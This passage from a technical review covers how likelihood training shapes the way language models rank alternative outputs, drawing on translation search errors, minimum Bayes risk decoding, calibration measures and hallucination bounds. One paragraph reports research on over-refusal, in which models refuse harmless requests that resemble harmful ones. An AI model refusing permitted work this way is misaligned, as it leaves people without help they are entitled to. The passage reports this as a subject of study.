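G is the gradient at the trained example, probability minus target, and η is the learning rate. K measures how much a parameter change that moves the logits for x also moves those for x′. A accounts for the constraint that probabilities sum to 1. In the 1,000-article example, K is large between any two articles for the pooling model and close to zero for the memorising one.

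The formula also applies to two responses to the same prompt, because a language model predicts each token from the prompt and the response so far. The expanded account in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes experiments with models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The researchers trained the models only on the preferred responses in 5,000 examples from HH-RLHF or a similar dataset, UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of 14 kinds of response.

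The references became steadily more probable. Paraphrases of the references, rejected responses and even unrelated English sentences became more probable at first, then less probable. Scrambled text became less probable throughout.

This happens because each update raises the probability of responses similar to the reference, while normalisation lowers the probability of everything else. As the reference's probability approaches 1, G shrinks, and updates no longer raise similar responses enough to offset the effect of normalisation. Early training therefore resembles the pooling model, and repeated passes over the same data move it towards the memorising one. In the early phase, the model raises the probability of a wide range of similar responses, whether or not they are good. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* offers this as a reason SFT alone may not be enough to align a model with human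 preferences.

In the pilot experiment by Hong and colleagues, training on chosen responses also raised the probability of the rejected ones, which fits this account. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt in the same conversational style, so a step towards one tends to make the other more probable too. Hong and colleagues suggest that the loss was guiding the model towards dialogue in general, although they put more weight on the missing penalty, which their method, ORPO, supplies. The pilot tracked the probabilities of the two kinds of response during training, but it did not measure ranking accuracy, which is how often the model ranks a chosen response above the rejected response to the same prompt.

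When the researchers paired a prompt with the reference answer to a different training prompt, that answer kept gaining probability throughout training, unlike the other kinds of response in the learning-dynamics experiments. It gained probability because it resembled the correct reference and because it was itself a training target for another question. Ren and Sutherland propose this as a possible cause of some hallucinations, in which a model answers one question with facts or phrases that belong to another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* gives the example of a model that, when asked for code to compute an F1 score, imports a nonexistent library function, "fscore". The name is plausible because people use it in informal discussion.

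The same kind of spillover can affect refusals. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the formula to over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The paper follows only the first token of each response to keep the calculation manageable.

This evidence is about probabilities, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* warns that a rise in the probability of correct responses need not mean better reasoning or alignment. Its analysis also reduces K to a single number for overall strength, although K is a matrix that can change both the direction and the size of an update. The hallucination account remains a hypothesis. The rise and fall of similar responses has better support because the researchers observed it directly and found consistent trends across models.

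### Too little data, or the wrong quantity

A model trained by maximum likelihood can rank alternatives badly because it has too little data to estimate how often people write each one, or because how often people write something differs from how good it is. More data of the same kind can fix only the first problem.

*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of a shortage. It compares SFT with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on a set of mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on twelve tests outside mathematics from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but did worse on the other tests.

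But reinforcement learning had used eight attempts per problem, so the researchers gave SFT more answers too. With about 39,000 correct answers, as many as reinforcement learning had produced, SFT nearly caught up outside mathematics. It caught up fully after they added 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers, perhaps because many of the intermediate steps were sound. The larger datasets also covered more of the rare solution methods. Test scores don't directly measure ranking, but these results suggest that some of the weakness people attribute to SFT comes from giving it a single answer per problem.

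If most writers repeated a misconception, a perfect maximum likelihood model would rank it first, no matter how much data it was trained on. The most probable output can be false even when most writers are right. Suppose 70% of summaries are accurate but divide evenly among ten wordings, while the other 30% are all the same false sentence. Each accurate wording has a probability of 0.07 and the false sentence has 0.30. A perfect model would rank the false sentence above every accurate summary, and an exact search for the most probable output would return it. Adding up the probabilities of outputs with the same meaning would rank the accurate meaning first, which is one reason to measure calibration over meanings instead of wordings.

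If SFT teaches a model to imitate, its results should depend on the quality of the responses it trains on. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) tests this on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT. Further SFT helped only when the new responses came from a stronger model, and it helped more the stronger that model was. Training on pairs of better and worse responses helped even when the better response came from a model weaker than the one being trained. Pairs whose better response came from a 3-billion-parameter model produced larger gains than SFT on responses from a 72-billion-parameter model. The comparison somewhat favours the pairs, because the researchers used the best-performing set of pairs for each strength of source model.

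*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) reports a similar contrast for one flaw, advice that loses sight of what the user is trying to achieve. In tests of the language model OLMo-2 7B at successive stages of training, the flaw appeared in 52.3% of responses to one family of questions both before and after SFT. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, it appeared in 13.8%. SFT did reduce another type of failure, in which the model did not follow the instruction properly. The two stages used different data as well as different losses, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from training on comparisons.

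## Do trained models rank better outputs higher, and is the target to blame if not?

A model learns something about the alternatives from similar examples, but how much that helps it rank them has to be tested. The most direct test is to generate several candidates for one input, score their quality, and check whether the model gives the better ones higher probabilities.

### How BART ranks its own summaries

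Liu and colleagues ran this test on BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They generated candidate summaries with diverse beam search, which favours candidates that differ from one another, and scored each one with ROUGE against the article's single reference. They then compared the probabilities BART gave to the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates for each article. BART gave the highest-scoring candidate the higher probability 54.80% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

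These weren't close calls. On ROUGE-1, the version of the score that counts single words, the best candidates averaged 53.99 and the worst 33.48.

Another measurement compared BART's probabilities for 16 candidate summaries per article with the candidates' ROUGE scores. It used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The correlation averaged 0.047 for BART's own candidates and 0.12 for candidates from a different summariser, PEGASUS.

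Length could distort such a comparison, because every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by another number below 1. Liu and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each log-probability by the summary's length raised to a power. They chose the power that gave the highest correlation on a validation set, so BART's correlation of 0.047 is about the best it could get with this kind of correction.

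ROUGE is a flawed measure, however. It scores the false "Police arrested two women" higher than the accurate paraphrase, so this test would mark a model wrong for ranking the paraphrase higher. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found the same weakness in BLEU. For a question about when to decide an election, some of their model's French translations used "ce choix" where the reference had "cette élection". Both are valid, but the masculine "choix" changes the form of later words, so these translations shared few word sequences with the reference and scored low.

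The scores are not arbitrary, though. Liu and colleagues later trained one summariser to rank by ROUGE and another to rank by BERTScore, which compares words using a neural network's representations of them. Each summariser's score also improved on the metric it was not trained with.

The test also measures only how well BART ranks plausible candidates, because all of them came from a search that discards improbable outputs. BART may separate summaries from gibberish very well, but the test would not show it. The test does measure the ranking that beam search uses to make its final choice.

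Liu and colleagues think maximum likelihood training is the likely cause, since it never compares alternative outputs. BART's training also included label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability onto the other tokens, but it divides that probability equally and so doesn't rank them. A version of the model that they also trained to rank candidates scored 79.63% on the same test. This shows that a model can learn the order from comparisons, but not that the lack of comparisons is the only reason BART ranks badly. By then, translation researchers had been arguing about the causes of a similar failure for five years.

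### Wider searches and worse translations

If more probable outputs were better, searching harder for them would improve results. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on the University of Edinburgh's 2016 translation systems for eight language pairs by increasing the beam size, the number of partial translations that beam search keeps at each step. Quality peaked and then fell in almost all of these neural systems, whereas wider beams had typically improved older statistical systems, with diminishing returns. The best beam size ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian.

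BART's ROUGE-1 score also fell, from 44.29 with a beam of 4 to 43.06 with a beam of 50 and 42.79 with a beam of 100.

Even a wide beam can miss the most probable output. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify it with certainty. Adding a token always lowers the probability of a partial translation, so a search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They started with the beam search result and searched all the translations that this rule didn't exclude.

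They applied the method to a standard English-to-German translation model, using 2,169 sentences. For 51.8% of them, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence marker.

| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the most probable output | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

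Beam search produced usable translations partly because it often failed to find the most probable one. A beam of 100 took ten times as long as a beam of 10 and still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

Other network designs had the same fault. The rate of empty translations was 47.7% for a recurrent network, 41.2% for a convolutional one and 25.8% for a larger transformer, which gave the best translations of the group. For source sentences of more than 40 tokens, the standard model's most probable output was almost always empty.

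### Why short outputs win

Suppose a good translation has 20 tokens with a geometric mean probability of 0.7. The probability of the whole sequence is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation has only one token, the end marker. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position, the empty translation outranks the good one.

A well-trained model can still rank an empty output above good translations. If one source sentence in a thousand had a blank translation, the correct probability for the blank would be 0.001. A good translation can have a lower probability than that because the total is split among so many good translations.

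Some researchers nevertheless blame training. Sountsov and Sarawagi, cited by Stahlberg and Byrne, argue that models which normalise probabilities one token at a time and are trained on finite data with regularisation underestimate the margin between a correct translation and a shorter one.

To find out how much of the failure was due to length, Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the exact search with a minimum output length. Excluding translations shorter than a quarter of the source sentence removed the empty ones, but many of the new highest-scoring translations were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source. The empty translations are therefore an extreme case of a general tendency towards short outputs.

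Exact search was then restricted to translations of exactly the same length as beam search's. On the 48% of the test set where this was feasible, both methods scored 37.0 BLEU, while unrestricted exact search scored only 27.2. So once the length was sensible, the most probable translation was about as good as beam search's. Requiring the reference's length instead raised the exact search score to 37.9.

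Length accounts for most of the collapse, but correcting for it doesn't make the most probable output the best one. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens raised exact search's score from 27.2 to 36.4, but ordinary beam search scored 37.0 without the correction. Koehn and Knowles found that a similar correction moved the best beam size to between 30 and 50 in nearly all cases, but quality still fell with larger beams. BART's correlation of 0.047 already includes a length correction.

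*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (Eikema and Aziz, 2020) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on open-ended generation that controlled for length by comparing texts of the same length. Human ratings rose with the texts' probability up to a point, then fell.

### Copied sentences and scattered translations

Ott and colleagues traced part of the beam problem to mistakes in the training data. In two standard datasets, English–French and English–German, between 1.1% and 2.0% of the translations were largely copies of the source sentence. Collecting text automatically from the web tends to introduce such errors.

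Their English–French model gave the first word of a copy a low probability, which roughly matched the rate of copying in the data, but after about three copied words it continued the copy with near certainty. A wide beam, unlike a narrow one, keeps the copy past its unlikely first word. The later copied words then barely lower its probability, while the real translations lose some at every word, so the copy ends up ranked above them. The share of copies in the output rose from 2.6% with greedy decoding to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

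To confirm the cause, Ott and colleagues took clean data and replaced some translations with copies of the source sentence. Replacing 1% of them lowered BLEU by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. Replacing 10% cut scores by more than half for every method except greedy decoding. When they filtered a noisy dataset and blocked copies during the search, most of the damage from wide beams disappeared.

BART learned a similar pattern by imitating its reference summaries. Liu and colleagues found the phrase "click here", which had once pointed to a link, in 331 of the 11,490 reference summaries in the test set and in 96 of BART's summaries.

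A copy can rank highest even if the model matches its data perfectly, for the same reason that one common false summary can outrank many accurate wordings. Ott and colleagues make this point and warn that their finding doesn't necessarily mean that the search or the model failed.

The sentence "The President cut off the speaker" made it possible to check the order of alternatives directly. It comes from the records of the European Parliament, so it occurs almost 800 times in the English–French training data, with 36 different translations. The model's probabilities for those translations matched their frequencies rather well. The theory of the loss predicts this when one input has many references, but almost no other sentence has so many.

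Elsewhere, the model spread its probability over too many outputs. Ott and colleagues measured how much two independent translations of the same sentence overlap. From English to French, the average was 44.5 BLEU for pairs of human translations and 28.6 for pairs of random samples from the model. The gap was smaller from English to German, at 32.1 for humans and 24.2 for the model. In the copying experiment with low levels of noise, the models also produced too few exact copies and, in their place, partial copies, which were never in the training data.

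Ott and colleagues suspect that the networks are too smooth to put probability on one sentence without also putting some on similar sentences. They mention in a footnote that models trained with sequence-level losses gave similar results. This counts against blaming cross-entropy alone, although they don't say which of the results the footnote covers.

### Exposure bias

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training, where a model continues reference prefixes, and generation, where it continues its own. It could also make rankings unreliable once a candidate departs from the training data. Koehn and Knowles suggested that neural translation models perform poorly in conditions unlike their training, including after the unlikely opening words that a wide beam keeps.

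This can't explain the empty translations. The model predicts the first token from the source sentence and an empty prefix, as it did for every training example, so the end marker's probability there comes from the conditions the model was trained for. It is also a poor explanation for the copies, because the training data contained copied prefixes and the model had learned how they continue.

Eikema and Aziz object more broadly that researchers had studied exposure bias only in outputs from beam search and similar methods, which select unusual prefixes by design. Random samples also build on the model's own earlier tokens, so if small mistakes generally grew into large ones, samples should drift away from human text. In their experiments, samples mostly matched human translations in length and word patterns better than beam search outputs did. This is evidence against a general drift, but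 it doesn't rule out smaller errors, because the average sample was still a worse translation than the beam search output.

Exposure bias remains a reasonable explanation for some of BART's ranking errors. BART's candidates depart from the reference, and once they do, the loss on that article never covers their prefixes. The low rank correlation isn't enough to distinguish this cause from the lack of comparisons between outputs in training, because either would lead to poor probabilities for outputs that differ from the references.

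### Is only the peak wrong?

Eikema and Aziz argue that critics had been judging translation models by their most probable output, which is weak evidence about the rest of the distribution. They trained models to translate between English and each of German, Nepali and Sinhala, in both directions, and held out 6,000 sentence pairs per language pair. They compared the human translations in those pairs with random samples from the models and with beam search outputs.

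The samples reproduced the lengths of the human translations fairly well and mostly matched their patterns of words and word pairs. Beam search outputs were usually shorter and matched the training data's word patterns less closely.

The samples also showed that the most probable output represents little of the model's distribution. For held-out sentences, 1,000 samples covered on average 16% to 58% of the total probability, depending on the language pair and direction. On test sentences from other sources, they covered less than 1% for Nepali and Sinhala. For up to 87% of those sentences, all 1,000 samples were different. The empty translation may be the most probable single output, but it appeared for only 3% to 33% of test sentences, and in those cases about once in the 1,000 samples.

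Eikema and Aziz conclude that searching for the most probable output is at least partly to blame. They recommend **minimum Bayes risk decoding**, which chooses the output that is most similar, on average, to the other outputs the model might produce. Speech recognition and older translation systems had used it for years.

The rule needs a measure of similarity, called a utility function. In this example, it is the share of words that two four-word summaries have in common:

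| Summary | Probability | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Police arrested two women (false) | 0.35 | 0.74 |
| Police arrested two men | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Police detained two men | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Officers arrested two men | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The average weights each comparison by the probability of the summary being compared against. "Police arrested two men" has probability 0.25. It shares all its words with itself and three of four with each of the others, so its average is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.81. The false summary is the most probable, but it shares only two words with each of the last two summaries, so its average is 0.74. An empty summary would average 0 because it shares no words with any of the four.

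Searching for the most probable output is a special case of the same rule, in which similarity is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others. An output's near-paraphrases therefore add nothing to its score.

No program can compare every possible output, so Eikema and Aziz drew 30 samples per sentence and used them both as the candidates and as the outputs to compare them with:

best candidate = the h that maximises (1/30) × Σ u(yₛ, h)

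Here u is the utility function and yₛ is each sample in turn. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of samples, because the method compares every sample with every other.

As the utility function they used METEOR, an overlap score that suits single sentences better than BLEU does. On the test sentences, the results in METEOR were:

| Directions | One random sample | Beam search | Minimum Bayes risk | Best of the 30 samples |
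|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, both ways | 23.6 | 37.1 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, both ways | 21.8 | 24.3 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

Minimum Bayes risk decoding did better where data was scarce and worse where it was plentiful. The comparison also favored it, because METEOR was used both to choose the translations and to score them. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) found that they could raise the score on any of their metrics by choosing a closely related utility function, but the method did not generally beat beam search. It also inherited the biases of its utility function, producing short translations when the metric rewarded precision and long ones when it rewarded coverage.

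Minimum Bayes risk decoding helped most by avoiding outliers. When about 10% of the training examples were copies of the source, beam search produced copies around half the time, while minimum Bayes risk decoding did so less than 10% of the time. It also produced fewer hallucinations (defined as translations almost completely unlike the reference) when the text came from an unfamiliar field such as law or software.

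These results support the claim that a distribution can be good even if its most probable output is bad, but they are weaker evidence that the distribution ranks its outputs well. Average lengths and word counts would hardly change if a model swapped the probabilities of a good and a bad translation of the same length. The last column of the table shows that the models could produce better translations than either decoding method chose, but the models' probabilities didn't identify these translations. Picking the best of the 30 samples required the reference.

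Minimum Bayes risk decoding can't fix a distribution that gives more probability to the wrong meaning, either. If the summaries about women had a larger total probability than the ones about men, and were as similar to each other as the ones about men were, it would choose a false summary.

### Grammar correction as a test

If having many valid outputs causes the problem, the problem should disappear in a task with few of them. *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding* (Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar, 2022) compared translation with grammatical error correction, in which a model rewrites a sentence to remove its mistakes. All the models were transformers of the same size, trained by minimising cross-entropy without label smoothing.

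They measured the uncertainty of a task by how much people's answers differ. For each sentence with several references, they counted the edits needed to turn one reference into another, averaged this over all pairs and divided by the average length. If one person writes "Police arrested two men" and another writes "Officers arrested two men", the difference is one word in four, or 0.25. Translation scored significantly higher than grammar correction for sentences of every length.

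Beam size also affected the two tasks differently. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and then dropped sharply, while grammar correction improved up to a beam of about 10 and then stayed level. Even with a beam of 500, the search missed the most probable translation for more than 20% of sentences in every language pair. In grammar correction, it never missed the most probable output with a beam larger than 10. The grammar model gave its most probable correction an average probability of about 40%, a substantial share of the distribution.

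The same pattern held across sentences within a task. When human translations of a sentence varied more, the model's 100 most probable translations tended to cover less of the total probability (rank correlation −0.53). Search errors also tended to be more common for such sentences, but this correlation was weaker (0.24).

A one-point target doesn't cause the beam problem on its own, because the grammar model was trained on the same kind of target without showing it. But the target could still contribute. When a sentence has only one or two good corrections, nearly all the probability belongs on the reference, so a one-point target leaves out very little, whereas it leaves out almost all the good translations when there are thousands. The result is what we would expect if the harm came from combining a single reference with a task that has many good answers.

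The two tasks also differ in how much output length can vary. A corrected sentence is mostly a copy of the input, so its length can't vary much and a short output is unlikely to rank first. And a score that stays level as the beam widens shows only that the most probable correction is good, not that the model ranks the second-best correction above the third.

### Probability and correctness in current language models

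Most of this work concerns translation systems from 2016 to 2022. For current language models, researchers usually ask whether the more probable answer is the correct one. They don't need ROUGE or BLEU for this, because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run the code a model writes.

In *When are likely answers right?*, Zenn and Geiping (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, using eight decoding methods and six sets of problems covering mathematics, science, medicine, general knowledge, programming and instruction following. Their results depend heavily on which answers one compares.

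Across the questions in a set, more probable answers were usually correct more often. The relationship was strongest for MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The main exception was instruction following, where base models, which had no post-training, tended to assign higher probability to responses that broke the instructions.

Zenn and Geiping then drew 32 responses to each question and ranked them by probability. For a single question, the correlation between probability and correctness was as likely to be negative as positive, and averaged about zero. MATH500 was the only benchmark with a positive average. Both base and post-trained models showed this pattern.

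The two findings are compatible because questions differ in difficulty. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly in nine attempts out of ten, always with a log-probability near −5, and a hard question correctly in two attempts out of ten, always near −50. Over all 20 answers, the more probable ones are usually right, but within either question, the probabilities don't indicate which attempts succeeded. A good correlation across questions therefore shows that a model's probabilities reflect difficulty, which is useful for deciding when to trust it. It doesn't show that the model correctly ranks alternative outputs for the same input, and a single reference doesn't specify how those alternatives should be ranked.

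Other researchers read the evidence more favourably. *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points* (2026) states that more probable continuations of a fixed prompt tend to be correct more often. It builds on *Reasoning with Sampling: Your Base Model is Smarter Than You Think* (2025), in which Karan and Du sample whole responses in proportion to their probability raised to a power α. With α = 4, a response twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. They found that a model sampled this way gave more probable responses and was more accurate on MATH500.

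Zenn and Geiping also found a positive average for single questions on that dataset, and only on that one, so the two sets of results conflict less than the claims do. Karan and Du warn that maximising probability is not necessarily best and recommend an intermediate value of α.

An identity in Zenn and Geiping's paper shows exactly when this kind of sharpening helps:

d/dα E[correct] = Cov(correct, log p)

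The left side is the change in expected accuracy as α increases. The right side is the covariance between correctness and log-probability among responses to the same prompt, drawn from the sharpened distribution. Sharpening doesn't change the order of the responses, so it can't correct a bad order. It helps if the more probable responses are more often correct, does harm if they are less often correct, and makes no difference if there is no relationship.

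Practical results are consistent with this. When Zenn and Geiping adjusted the settings of a decoding method, the outputs nearly always became more probable, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. They also tested self-consistency, which generates many responses and picks the most common final answer, and found that counting every response equally generally worked better than weighting each by its probability. Self-consistency is in effect minimum Bayes risk decoding with a similarity of 1 for responses that reach the same answer and 0 for the rest, so it also benefits from pooling different wordings.

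The lack of comparisons in training may explain the weak correlation, but a simpler possible explanation is that differences in phrasing affect the sequence probability more than differences in correctness do. A written solution may have hundreds of tokens, most of which concern phrasing. If only a few determine whether the answer is right, their effect on the sequence probability can be small by comparison, even when the model's probabilities for those few tokens are good.

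The study also has limits that could hide a real relationship. Zenn and Geiping sampled at a low temperature, so all 32 responses were fairly probable, much like BART's candidates. They capped responses at 3,072 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' extended reasoning for the main experiments, because with it on, the models often reached the cap before answering. The results may not apply to the much larger reasoning models in use today.

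The correlation, though weak, tended to be higher for questions that a model answered correctly more often, but the results varied widely. Probability was therefore most useful for choosing among responses when a random choice was already likely to be right.

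## What does the missing signal do to calibration?

As Zenn and Geiping found, a model's probabilities can indicate which questions it is likely to get right without indicating which of its answers to a single question is correct. Most research on calibration concerns the comparison across questions. But writers on sequence models use the word for at least four properties:

| Property | What it requires |
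|---|---|
| Token calibration | Tokens with a probability of 30% come next 30% of the time |
| Calibration over meanings | When the most probable meaning has a total probability of 70%, it is correct 70% of the time |
| Calibrated diversity | The model spreads its probability over acceptable outputs as widely as it should |
| Order by quality | Better outputs have higher probabilities |

Zhao and colleagues use "calibration" in the name of their method, sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), to mean ordering outputs by quality. Skobelev and colleagues' collision ratio measures diversity.

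### One kind of calibration without another

Suppose the correct answer is "Paris, France" for 60% of a set of questions and "Rome, Italy" for the other 40%, and a model can't tell the questions apart. It gives "Paris" a probability of 0.6. Then, whichever city comes first, it gives "France" 0.6 and "Italy" 0.4. These numbers match how often each word occurs, so the tokens are calibrated. But the complete answer "Paris, France" gets a probability of only 0.36, although it is right 60% of the time. "Paris, Italy", which is never right, gets 0.24, more than the 0.16 for "Rome, Italy", which is right 40% of the time.

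Kalai and Vempala (2024) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that trigram models, which predict each word from the previous two, are naturally calibrated on tokens but mostly generate gibberish.

Calibration over meanings doesn't guarantee a good ranking either, because the usual test checks only the most probable answer. A model could give its top three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when they are right 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. It would pass the test even though its second and third answers are in the wrong order.

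A model can also rank answers correctly but give them the wrong probabilities. If the correct probabilities of three answers are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, raising them to the fourth power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 0.993, 0.007 and 0.0004. The order is the same, but the model now gives 99% probability to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

Diversity is also separate from ranking. Asked for a random season, a model might give "spring" a probability of 0.91 and the other three seasons 0.03 each. It ranks every valid answer above every invalid one, but its effective number of choices is about 1.5 instead of four. Another model might give each season 0.15 and "January" 0.40. It spreads probability evenly across the valid answers, but its most probable answer is invalid.

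### Expected calibration error

The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers collect N answers, each with a confidence between 0 and 1, sort them into bins of similar confidence, and compute

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) × |acc(B) − conf(B)|

Here |B| is the number of answers in a bin, acc(B) is the share of them that are correct, and conf(B) is their average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 48 of those are correct. Their accuracy is 0.80, so the gap is 0.10. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.5 and 22 are correct. Their accuracy is 0.55, so the gap is 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.08.

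A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has an ECE of zero and an accuracy of 25%. Its probabilities don't rank the options.

Another measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. It does measure order, but usually only between answers to different questions.

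### Base models and the meaning of their answers

Base models are usually well calibrated on next tokens. That is enough for calibrated answers to multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one letter. But for an open question, the model divides the probability of one answer among wordings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether base models are calibrated when these wordings count as one answer. They drew 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped those that gave the same answer. For mathematics they mostly matched the final answers, and for factual questions they used a second language model. The model's confidence is the share of responses in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 responses mean Paris, for example, the confidence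 is 0.70.

They ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2, and two factual ones, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, after writing out their reasoning.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning first. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were about as well calibrated as large ones, and calibration was unrelated to accuracy. The cross-entropy loss never adds up the probabilities of different wordings, so this is the best evidence that maximum likelihood training can calibrate something it does not directly supervise.

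### How the loss rewards correct confidence

Nakkiran and colleagues explain the result with local loss optimality, which means that no adjustment from a given set would lower the model's loss on new examples.

Take all the questions on which a model gives its most probable meaning a total probability c, and let a be the share of them on which that meaning is correct. Multiply the probability of every wording of that meaning by a factor exp(τ), then rescale so that everything sums to 1. The average loss changes by

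ΔL(τ) = log(1 − c + c × exp(τ)) − a × τ

The slope of the average loss at τ = 0 is c − a, the model's confidence minus its accuracy. If the model is 70% confident but right only 60% of the time, the slope is 0.10, so reducing τ lowers the loss. The best factor e^τ is 0.643. Multiplying the odds of the model's answer by this factor brings its confidence down to 0.60 and lowers the average loss on these questions by 0.023. If c equals a, no factor lowers the loss.

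Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general version for any way of grouping outputs. A model is calibrated on its most probable group if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss, even when the factor can depend on the confidence.

As in the example of the 1,000 news articles, this works only by averaging over many inputs. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of the top meaning by the same factor, so the order of those wordings stays the same, as does the order of all the other outputs among themselves. The theorem therefore constrains only the total probability of the top meaning.

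In principle, calibrating every group's probability would constrain the rest, but Nakkiran and colleagues don't expect models to achieve this. When many answers are possible, the set of necessary adjustments becomes too large to learn from the available examples.

### When the theory predicts calibration

The theorem does not prove that training produces a model with this property. Nakkiran and colleagues assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Their assumption is plausible partly because developers of language models watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy even as the held-out loss rises, which may explain why some classifiers are badly overconfident.

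An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict its own answer early enough. To make "Paris" answers less likely overall, the model has to change the probabilities from the first token onwards, so it must estimate, before it writes anything, how likely its response is to end up meaning Paris. It can do this without determining whether Paris is correct.

The theory also requires that the model be trained with cross-entropy and that the test questions resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised by poor calibration on TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions.

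Reasoning breaks the condition about early prediction, because a model usually can't predict what answer a long calculation will reach. Base models that reasoned through mathematics problems were indeed miscalibrated, but they were underconfident. For example, if 20 of 50 responses reach the right answer and the other 30 are spread over many wrong ones, the confidence in the most common answer is only 0.40, although in such cases that answer is nearly always right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

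To test the condition directly, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. Calibration was good where the predictions were accurate. The add-ons did worst at predicting the result of written reasoning, and calibration was also poor there. This supports the mechanism, though the test covered 15 combinations of model and response style on one dataset.

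### Why a calibrated model can produce falsehoods

A model with no information about someone's birthday is perfectly calibrated if it gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. If it then picks a date, it is wrong 364 times out of 365.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this should happen with facts that follow no pattern. The estimate uses the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. Alan Turing developed a method that uses this share to estimate the probability that the next example will concern something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, about 20% of further examples should concern people who aren't in the data. A base model should therefore be wrong on at least 20% of birthday facts.

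The precise bound holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays), and δ measures miscalibration. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 0.20, the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ.

δ is the gap between the share of the model's outputs whose probability under the model exceeds a chosen threshold and the share of training examples whose probability does. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the size of the loss's slope when one scales the probabilities of all outputs above the threshold. Ordinary training should bring that slope close to zero, for much the same reason that Nakkiran and colleagues give. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but in this example its δ would be at least 0.18.

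The bound doesn't make all falsehoods inevitable. In their earlier proof, which did not include questions or "I don't know" answers, Kalai and Vempala noted that errors in arithmetic, or about facts that appear often in the training data, have no similar statistical cause.

If the data contain no clue to a person's birthday, no training method can teach a model to rank the right date first, so the missing order of the alternatives does not result from the choice of loss. Comparisons between outputs could teach the model to prefer "I don't know" to a guess, but common tests reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, with no points for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average. Kalai and colleagues propose telling models how confident they should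 be before answering, and penalizing wrong answers accordingly. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, and the same guess would lose 8 points on average.

### Valid tokens mixed with invalid ones

Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about next-token probabilities in 14 models. They count a token as valid if at least one acceptable output continues from it, and they tested two properties:

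- **Order calibration** requires every valid token to be at least as probable as every invalid one.
- **Shape calibration** requires each token's probability to be proportional to the number of valid outputs that continue from it.

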